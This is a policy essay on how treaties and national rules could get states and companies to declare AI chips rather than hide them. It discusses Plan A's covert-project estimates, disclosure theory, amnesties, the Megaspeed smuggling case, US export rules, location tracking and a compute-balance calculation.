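Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to Plan A, reports the project's calculation that a state that had hidden 1.5 per cent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. He says the post is his own opinion and not endorsed by the project. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), apparently from one of the plan's authors, estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the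 deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of building AI at the level of top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The reply also estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal itself collapses or badly degrades by then.

So by the plan's estimate, a political breakdown is five times as likely as a successful secret project. That should affect how much treaty members spend on searching for the last hidden chips, especially if the search makes the treaty harder to keep.

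These numbers come from a model, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team that built it had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The result also depends on when the deal starts. The paper includes a warning that hidden projects are much more worrying if AI is already speeding up its own development at that point. A cheat could then begin with better software and need fewer chips.

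A critic in that discussion objects to the reliance on compute. The critic counts 1.5 million H100e as at least 1.5 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) and assumes that a human brain needs only one. On that assumption, a brainlike design could turn a small hidden stock into a superintelligence. The apparent author replies under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that people have long thought about brainlike designs without success, and that sudden leaps that cut hardware needs sharply have been rare. This record is a reasonable guide to the next few years but a weak one for a decade or more, and the plan has to last until 2040.

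### Managed growth or a strict halt

Some critics would rather have the great powers stop making AI chips and destroy much of the existing stock. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, a commenter who appears to be Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, accepts that this might be as good as Plan A. But he argues that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would give little geostrategic advantage while everyone else's stock was growing, but might give a significant one under a strict halt. He imagines that by 2040 the hidden team has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, while diplomats are still arguing about how to restart.

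The arithmetic supports him. If the hidden GPUs are H100s, 100,000 of them are 0.5 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, but only 0.05 per cent of the 200 million that exist in 2029 under Plan A. Under a halt, their share stays at 0.5 per cent. If governments then destroy nine-tenths of the declared chips, it rises to nearly 5 per cent. A halt therefore raises S in the holder's calculation and lowers D, because declared chips have few permitted uses or are destroyed.

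His critic answers that a halt also changes the other terms. The critic understands that most GPUs break after about five years of use, and a hidden project could not buy new ones. The critic also thinks there is an over 70 per cent chance that espionage would uncover the project, and expects that the other side would then bomb it. A 70 per cent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 11 per cent a year. The critic adds that even a very capable secret AI would need factories and robots to act on the world, and there would be far fewer of them after a halt.

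Another participant doubts that fear of AI would stop the great powers from cheating on an agreed limit. This participant argues that each can gain by building something slightly more powerful than would be best for both, so a shared fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit and then cheat on it too. The critic replies that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating.

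Ageing can partly replace dilution, but it is slower. At an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, 39,000 of 100,000 chips still work after ten years. If the total stock grows 2.25-fold a year, their share of it falls by more than that in the first two years. A treaty that stops chip production should therefore put more effort into finding the existing stock before it starts destroying declared chips.

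*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026) describes a risk that managed growth itself creates. The declared data centres fill up with chips that the treaty bars from AI research, and if the deal fails, their owners can turn them to that research very quickly. Such a breakout requires no hidden chips. The paper argues that the danger depends on what would have happened without the plan. If a compute shortage would have kept AI progress gradual, the accumulated chips could cause a sudden acceleration that the world would otherwise have avoided.

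Plan A would let each side destroy the other's chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to continue working. A side that attempted a breakout would therefore risk losing its declared chips. But the same threat gives each side a reason to hide chips, since hidden chips would be the only ones a rival couldn't switch off. A cautious general might want a few for insurance, even with no plan to build anything forbidden. Plan A thus lowers the strategic premium through dilution but partly restores it by putting declared chips at risk.

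### Why silence looks like guilt, and why states may still prefer it

Staying silent is risky even if the chips are never discovered, because others draw conclusions from silence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that if a seller can prove the quality of its goods at no cost, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof.

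To apply this argument to chips, suppose ten states hold hidden stocks of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 units, and each can prove its figure. If all stay silent, outsiders assume each holds the average, 4.5. This overestimates the stocks of the states with 0 to 4 units, so they prove their figures. The average of the silent states is now 7, so the states with 5 and 6 units do the same. That leaves 7, 8 and 9, with an average of 8, so the state with 7 proves its figure, and then the state with 8. Only the state with 9 units is still silent, and outsiders can infer its stock from its silence.

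This chain breaks easily because it requires the holder to have proof, be able to show it cheaply, and know that others know this. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that if some honest parties may have no evidence, a guilty one can hide among them. A small company that never recorded its chips' serial numbers could be one of those honest parties. An authority can limit this excuse by requiring buyers to keep purchase records well before declarations are due.

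People are also less sceptical of those who withhold information than the theory predicts, as Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). An official should therefore decide in advance what a missing declaration will mean, instead of relying on colleagues to become suspicious.

The greatest obstacle for states is that they can't prove they have no hidden chips. A government can show inspectors the chips at a hundred sites, but no document proves that there isn't another site. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction. For years afterwards it could not convince inspectors that the weapons were gone, and in 2003 the United States invaded partly because it read the gaps in Iraq's account as concealment. The unravelling argument therefore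 works badly for a whole country, though it works for a company with complete receipts.

Some states also want others to be unsure what they have. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a small power that can refuse inspections so that a big power can't tell whether it is armed. Doubt deters attack without the expense of a weapon, so ambiguity can substitute for arming and may even reduce proliferation. A state that has hidden nothing can therefore benefit from refusing inspection.

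The model probably fits chips less well than nuclear weapons. A suspected nuclear weapon deters because it could be used tomorrow, but a suspected data centre would need months or years to produce anything frightening, so it is more likely to make rivals hurry. A weak state might still want to keep the doubt alive if its neighbours believed it had, say, a cyber weapon trained in secret.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states that would gain from a deal may still reject inspection. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that it helps an enemy to attack. Where no level of monitoring does both, the states go on arming. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Declared use of chips is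 likewise worth less to a state that fears an enemy would use the chip register to choose targets.

Plan A would severely test whether declaring chips can be made more attractive than hiding them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, asks why China would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history when it trails the United States by perhaps eight months in AI and leads in many other industries. It also argues that either side might use the power to destroy chips for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on GPUs than America's, China could gain from destroying both stocks. Deciding whether a rival's AI was about to become dangerous would also depend on disputed expert judgement, with no equivalent of the radar that can show missiles in the air.

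A reply defending the plan says that whoever is behind has more reason to want a deal. It concedes that the case for China's consent would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports a related worry that China might accept equality in AI but not an agreement that locks in American superiority. A state offered such an agreement gains little by declaring its chips, whatever the penalty for hiding them. Better terms for declared chips would do more to change its mind than adding inspectors.

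### Amnesties, late fees and buybacks

When a new duty to declare takes effect, some holders will already have broken another rule. A company that bought smuggled chips, for example, would confess by declaring them. Suppose the authority would seize the chips and impose the full penalty of 5 units. Declaring is then worth −5. For a commercial holder with no strategic premium, hiding is worth 3 minus a 41 per cent chance of losing 5, which comes to 0.95. So this holder hides the chips even though it has no secret ambition.

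On the same figures, the holder will accept any amnesty that leaves them with more than 0.95 units. If the authority lets the holder keep the chips, whose declared use is worth 5 units, it can charge a late fee of up to about 4 units. If it takes the chips, it must pay about a fifth of their value in declared use. Assuming this value equals the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, a payment of roughly $6,000 a chip would be enough, and it would be too low for anyone to profit by smuggling chips to sell to the government.

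A holder with a strategic premium of 5 units would want much more and would accept a fee of at most about 1 unit. An amnesty with a substantial fee would therefore lead traders to declare their chips, but not holders who want them for strategic reasons. Inspectors would then have fewer hidden stocks to look for, but each one would be more worrying because its holder would be more likely to have a strategic use for it.

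A chip register could limit how prosecutors use declarations, as Congress did for gun registrations in 1968. That year the US Supreme Court held in *Haynes v. United States* that the government could not convict a man for failing to register an illegal gun if registering it would have incriminated him. Congress responded by forbidding prosecutors to use registrations as evidence of earlier offences, and it opened a short amnesty. American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, but their managers may refuse to sign a filing that could send them to prison.

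### How well confession schemes have worked

The US Commerce Department's export-control office already rewards companies that report their own violations. Its guidelines, revised in September 2024, halve the base penalty for self-disclosure and treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A company that considers only the fine has reason to disclose only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 50 per cent, which over five years means about 13 per cent a year. In practice the terms are better, because the office closes most self-disclosures with a warning or no action.

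The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In January 2024 the office reported a rise in disclosures of potentially serious violations after it had taken a tougher stance on companies that stayed silent. But new controls on trade with Russia had also added many rules that companies could violate, so the policy may explain little of the rise. MilliporeSigma, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, is a clearer case. In May 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the company after it promptly reported that one of its salespeople was helping a buyer send its products to China. Reporting was easy for MilliporeSigma because it could present itself as the victim of its own employee. It would be much harder for a firm whose directors had approved the purchase of smuggled chips.

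Offshore bank accounts are a larger test case. In 2009 the United States forced the Swiss bank UBS to hand over customers' names, then opened a programme in which people with undeclared foreign accounts paid back taxes and a penalty and, in return, usually avoided prosecution. By the time the Internal Revenue Service closed the programme in 2018, more than 56,000 taxpayers had used it and paid $11.1 billion. Disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017. The standard penalty rose from 20 per cent of the undeclared assets in 2009 to 27.5 per cent in 2012, so people who waited faced a higher rate.

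In *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), Niels Johannesen, Patrick Langetieg, Daniel Reck and colleagues estimate that the wider enforcement drive led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most did so outside the official programmes, by starting to report the accounts without admitting that they had broken the law before. The threat of discovery evidently mattered more than the formal pardon, and many holders preferred a route that required no confession.

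A chip authority could offer such a route by registering chips without asking how the owner got them. But it would then not learn what the owner knows about smugglers. The US tax programme obtained comparable information by requiring participants to identify their banks and advisers. Charging a lower fee to owners who name their suppliers would recover some of what the authority would otherwise miss.

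An amnesty can also encourage further offences. Dominika Langenmayr's *Voluntary disclosure of evaded taxes* (2017) argues that a permanent option to confess makes evasion less risky, and finds signs that evasion by Americans increased after the 2009 programme began. Chip buyers would reason the same way if they expected another amnesty every few years. A government can reduce this effect by covering only chips bought before it announced the scheme and by raising the fee as the deadline approaches.

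A government that grants a grace period without requiring firms to declare their chips misses a chance to find out where the chips are. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, US guidance lets firms that bought controlled computing hardware without a licence keep operating it until further notice. FDD mentions no requirement that the firms report what they hold. They get most of what an amnesty would give them without having to give the government a list of their chips. The government could have let them keep operating the hardware only if they filed serial numbers and locations within, say, 90 days.

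Buybacks have a similar weakness if nobody knows the size of the total stock. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms after the Christchurch attacks of 2019 and bought them back during an amnesty. Owners handed in or modified about 60,000. The country had no register of these guns, and its Auditor-General reported in 2020 that nobody could say what proportion the scheme had reached. A chip authority is better placed because it can compare the number of chips it buys back with the total in the makers' production records.

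Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, so a treaty between the United States and China would have to deal with them. If China declared these chips, their serial numbers could lead American prosecutors to the sellers, but leaving them out would make its first declaration false. Washington could demand their return, but that would sharply reduce what China gains from declaring. An easier solution is to let China keep the chips under inspection and count them towards any limit on its total, while prosecutors remain free to pursue sellers using evidence from outside the declaration. American politicians would object, with some justification, that this rewards theft. The alternative is a treaty that begins with a large hidden stock that both governments know about.

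States also need a way to correct a declaration years later. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons about mustard agent and shells that his government had left out of its declaration. Inspectors verified them, and Libya added them to the stock to be destroyed. A chip treaty that punished every late entry equally would give a new government a reason to keep hiding chips its predecessor had not declared.

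## Keeping private owners from building up undeclared chips

Companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a government can declare its country's stock accurately only if companies tell it what they hold. Even a government that wants to hide some of its own chips has reasons to stop private owners from building up undeclared ones.

### Why a government would police its own companies

A company's hidden chips can look like government cheating. Foreign inspectors who find 50,000 undeclared chips in a private warehouse can't easily tell whether ministers knew, and suspicion alone can harm the country. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that under its November 2026 rule, the US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls and could respond with import restrictions.

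A very large hoard of chips could also give its owner power that the government cannot check. Astral Codex Ten argues that if AI stays under human control, one company will by default win the present race, and that it might even overthrow its government. A chip register alone would not prevent this, but officials who know where the chips are can inspect them or cut off their electricity.

Some owners would sell their chips to buyers in countries that can't buy them legally, where they fetch a higher price. If the owner never registered a chip, no register will show that it has gone. The buyer may be the government's main rival. Other owners might keep their chips and use them illegally, such as to train a model for cyber-attacks.

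Hidden chips also disrupt a government's planning and make forecasts of electricity demand wrong. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, 55 of which have begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA. The country's trade minister, Johari, says the government needs to know who is behind each project and where it is.

The same problem would arise under a treaty limit. Suppose a treaty allows a country 1 million H100e, and officials think companies may be hiding up to 50,000. To be sure of staying within the limit, the officials must keep the declared total at 950,000. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the country gives up the open use of about $1.55 billion worth of chips.

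### When a government would rather not know

Other governments might tolerate a private hoard of undeclared chips because they could deny knowing about it. In 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to passing on nuclear technology and said he had acted without the government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him. Outsiders still disagree about how much the state knew.

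A state can expect a smaller penalty when a private company hides the chips, because the state can deny responsibility. Under the previous section's starting assumptions, a state that hides chips in its own buildings loses about 2 units to penalties on average. If rivals would blame it for a private hoard in only one case in four, the average loss falls to about 0.5. But the state has less control over a private hoard, because the company may refuse to hand over the chips or may already have sold them.

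A treaty could remove this advantage by making each state answerable for all the chips on its territory, whether or not it knew about them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise those companies. But under such a chip treaty, an honest government that reported a hoard it had discovered would be admitting a breach. The treaty should therefore excuse a state that finds a private stock and reports it before anyone else does.

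A government can also tolerate a hoard simply by acting slowly, which looks much the same as being careful.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's findings that it began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business, became the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, and imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through affiliates by November 2025. That money would buy 115,000 H100s at $40,000 each, the price that Astral Codex Ten gives. This is over a third of the 300,000 H100e that a cheating state hides in Plan A's pessimistic case. The estimate is rough, because some of the money may have been spent on other equipment and newer chips cost more.

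It was unclear until November 2026 whether Megaspeed could legally rent chips to its Chinese customers. Shipping the chips to China without a licence, which investigators suspect it did, would clearly violate US export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US Justice Department had not charged it by late November 2026, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

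US authorities opened their investigation in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that his general counsel had stopped the sales after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang also admitted in public for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was involved.

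The case attracted wide attention because of Jensen Huang's past relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. The US Attorney General said in November that his department had reached no conclusion, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Jensen Huang testified that he never suspected her and that his business team managed the Megaspeed account. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, a chip authority should not rely on a seller alone to check the seller's largest customers.

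Singapore's police are investigating whether servers that companies exported through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere other than where the companies had declared. This would be an offence in Singapore even though the servers never entered its market.

Malaysian officials gave differing accounts within a week. Johari said on 10 November that Malaysia had not begun investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips, and that it "has never cleared" either company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The home minister then said police had been looking since April 2025 into the use of Malaysia to evade US chip controls. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*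 reported that Johari's ministry was leading that inquiry. The statements may be compatible, because the home minister did not say whether the inquiry covered either company. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Malaysia was tolerating a hoard, moving slowly or protecting an investigation. Malaysia also had less of a duty to act than the headlines suggested, since its trade ministry says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

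The US government was also slow to act, with the Commerce Department putting Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV.

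The listing also covers six firms linked to Megaspeed. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which calls the decision "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed or the six other firms any goods under US export control, and Commerce will normally refuse it.

Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to chips, because Commerce left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the presumption of refusal still matters. Malaysia has said it will tell its data centres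 not to host or serve any of the seven firms, which could affect chips that Megaspeed already has.

### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November, a week before the listing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, released a rule on remote access to AI chips. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

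A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. At the speed MIRI assumes, 750 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, so a customer just below the threshold can still train a sizeable model.

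Linked data centres that share workloads count as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Unconnected ones apparently count separately. Commerce would have to compare providers' customer lists to notice a company that rents smaller amounts from several of them.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts using them to serve a restricted company above the threshold, it needs US authorisation. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says the bureau will judge these applications case by case.

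Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten explains. A treaty could apply the same presumption to states, so that a government that declines to ask its data centres about their customers could not claim ignorance.

Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to almost anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, and that the department can add others. The exemption for companies with US headquarters depends on regular reports, but lawyers disagree about who must file them. Katten says the recipient must, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues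 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says whoever exports or transfers the chips must.

A court could yet strike down the part of the rule that covers remote access. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and it supported a bill to bring remote access under them. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau apparently thought it needed new powers. The licences for physical shipments to the five countries rest on older authority and look safer.

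The rule does not create a chip register. For example, it does not require the operator of a data centre in Germany with no restricted customers to tell the US government how many chips the centre holds.

### Sales records, customer checks and resale reports

Sales records are the natural place to start, because a handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. If a buyer declares fewer chips than the maker sold to it, the records show the difference. The records become less useful with each resale, and Huang told senators that the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer".

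A chip authority that collects sales records also needs staff to compare them with declarations, and a set date for doing so. US drug companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012 and reported the shipments to a federal database. The reports included huge deliveries to small towns, but the authorities failed to stop the oversupply.

Customer checks can reveal what a sales record leaves out, such as the real owner of a company with a new name. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set extra checks for chip factories and the firms that package chips. Under the November rule, these firms need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out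 that Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption, so a check meant to catch front companies also affects honest firms.

A customer check misses shell companies with convincing paperwork, and it goes out of date when a customer changes owners. Bessent asked whether Nvidia had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". A host that only rents out space may also have agreed to keep its tenants' affairs confidential.

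In another Singapore case, prosecutors have to prove their allegation that two companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from a firm called Aperia International, in 41 transactions, despite having reason to believe the servers were linked to crime. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports no link between this case and Megaspeed.

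Resale reports close some of the gap by making each owner name the next one. Under Plan A, a company that buys AI chips would need the government's permission to resell them. Malaysia has had a narrower rule since July 2025, which requires a permit to export or re-export high-performance US AI chips or to move them through the country. But importing the chips doesn't require a permit, so officials don't count them on arrival and may be unable to tell when some leave without one.

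Resale reports are useful even though smugglers don't file them, because after a few years every registered chip should have a named owner. If an inspector finds a chip anywhere other than with its named owner, the last owner on record has to explain how it got there.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

In some location checks, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

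This method detects a chip that responds from too far away, and it gives inspectors a reason to visit when a chip stops responding. However, a chip that stops responding may also be broken, in storage or disconnected, and one that stays where it should be can still be used by a forbidden customer.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

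The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not voted on this one as of early December. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions on remote access and might give the November rule firmer legal support.

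Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version of the bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, and that periodic audits would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for a regular audit and that inspections should be random or at short notice. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until late 2027.

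In March, the chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. This settles most of the argument about whether tracking is possible, but it remains unclear how well the software works when an owner tries to defeat it.

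### Import and electricity reports in Malaysia

Malaysia's planned law on disclosing GPU imports and electricity use would close the gap in its export permits by letting officials compare the GPUs entering the country with those leaving. But officials would also need to know the chip models, because an H20 has only a fraction of an H100's computing power. Johari has not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers.

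Electricity use can expose a badly wrong claim. A site that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw roughly 10 megawatts when they are all working. If it draws only 3, most of the chips may be idle, still in boxes or somewhere else, and an inspector should visit the site. A reading of 10 megawatts does not prove the chips are there, because other machines could be using the power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that variation in chips' actual power draw and the lack of physical audits could undermine Malaysia's scheme.

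Power bookings may also help. Malaysia plans to bill data centres for capacity they reserve but don't use, which would make it expensive to book electricity for a site that stays empty. In February 2026 a data-centre company told its lenders that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site from Megaspeed to another customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. That capacity could run about 68,000 H100e. If Megaspeed had already bought chips for that space, an investigator could reasonably ask where they went, though tenants change their plans for many lawful reasons.

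As of early December, none of this is law. The trade ministry is gathering customer information from operators while it waits for the US government to clarify its rule.

### Inspection

Only inspection checks the machines themselves, but the Megaspeed case shows that a visit may settle little. In December 2025 the company said that the US export-control bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The Malaysian ministry later said that its visits were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone. Nvidia says it could not inspect everything it wanted to see.

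Inspectors need a list of the chips an owner received to check which are missing. The New York Times counted more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. If investigators had the serial numbers from those shipments, they could ask to see particular chips, and each missing one would need an explanation. In November Megaspeed hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs, but investigators would have to compare that inventory with the sellers' records to find out whether any are missing.

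Inspectors also need to know which building to visit, and an informant can tell them. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the bill would also protect informants from retaliation and require an investigation of each credible report within 60 days. In the earlier example of a hidden site that 50 people know about, if rewards tripled each person's chance of talking, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 9.5 to 26 per cent.

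### The surveillance objection

Many people objected that Plan A would require an "Orwellian" surveillance state to track every AI chip. Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that these chips are expensive industrial goods. An H100 costs more than any computer most people will ever own, and regulators would deal with a small number of factories and data centres.

He compares the plan with US rules on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and record sales, and which most people hardly notice. He guesses that chip prices would rise by perhaps a few per cent and that the industry would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying their regulation is, though a chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile. He also notes that in January 2026 the US government made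 chipmakers check their customers, and their customers' customers, and that he found no protest from Plan A's critics.

The reply is convincing for owners with thousands of chips. The comparison with medicines is less reassuring about customers. People who rent computing time are the nearest equivalent of patients, and pharmacies enter patients' prescriptions in a database that doctors across the state can consult. At the threshold of the November rule, such a customer is still a sizeable business, since renting 750 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year. If governments lower their thresholds to keep up with better algorithms, the checks will reach university laboratories and small firms, and eventually individuals.

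Alexander accepts that household devices could one day matter. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. If consumer hardware production were on course to double, which he expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan suggests either tradable limits on production or new chip designs that cannot train AI, neither of which would require people to license their laptops.

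A foreign company's government may regard location tracking as spying, because Fleet Intelligence can report to the US government where the company's processors are. A Malaysian analyst quoted by The Straits Times recommends a secure, confidential way for data centres to report, so that authorities can identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Tracking software could similarly report only whether each chip is still in its approved country. That would be enough to detect smuggling across a border, but inspectors looking for a hoard inside the country would need the address.

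## Calculating the gap between chips made and chips declared

An authority can test a country's declaration by setting it against what factories, sellers and customs offices recorded. The result is a compute balance:

gap = opening stock + production + imports − exports − documented destruction − chips in transit − declared stock

If every record is right and the declaration is complete, the gap is zero. The table shows the calculation for an invented country, with a guess at the likely error in each entry.

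| Entry | H100e | Main records | Assumed error (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600,000 | Sellers' past sales, buyers' invoices | 30,000 |
| Production | +100,000 | Factory and packaging logs | 2,000 |
| Imports | +400,000 | Shipping lists, customs entries | 12,000 |
| Exports | −60,000 | Customs entries in both countries | 3,000 |
| Documented destruction | −10,000 | Certificates | 1,000 |
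| In transit | −30,000 | Transfer notices, carriers' records | 6,000 |
| Declared stock | −960,000 | Chip register | 9,600 |
| Gap | 40,000 | | about 34,000 |

If the errors are independent, the error in the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 34,000 H100e, so a gap of 40,000 could easily come from bad records. Most of the error comes from the opening stock. If the authority cut that error from 30,000 to 6,000, the total would fall to about 18,000.

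The account should list chips by model and convert them to H100e only at the end. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put China's stock at 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025. The chip counts behind ChinaTalk's estimate, described below, add up to a similar 4.8 million inside China, but those chips equal only 1.8 million H100e. An official who subtracted that H100e figure from CSIS's chip count would wrongly conclude that almost 3 million chips were missing.

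### Where each entry goes wrong

The opening stock is the number of chips in the country on the first day of the account. The authority has to take this number from somebody else's records, usually the sellers', rather than from the country's first declaration. If the country had already hidden 50,000 chips and left them out of that declaration, they would be missing from both sides of the account, and every later balance would come out at zero.

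To measure a factory's chip production, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking the factory's purchases of materials and watching its gates. The last idea comes from the missile treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union each posted 30 monitors near the other's missile assembly plants.

Those checks matter because a factory can understate its yield, the share of its chips that work. A factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and some always fail. Suppose it processes 100,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large chips. If it reports a yield of 60 per cent but achieves 65 per cent, 300,000 working chips appear in no record.

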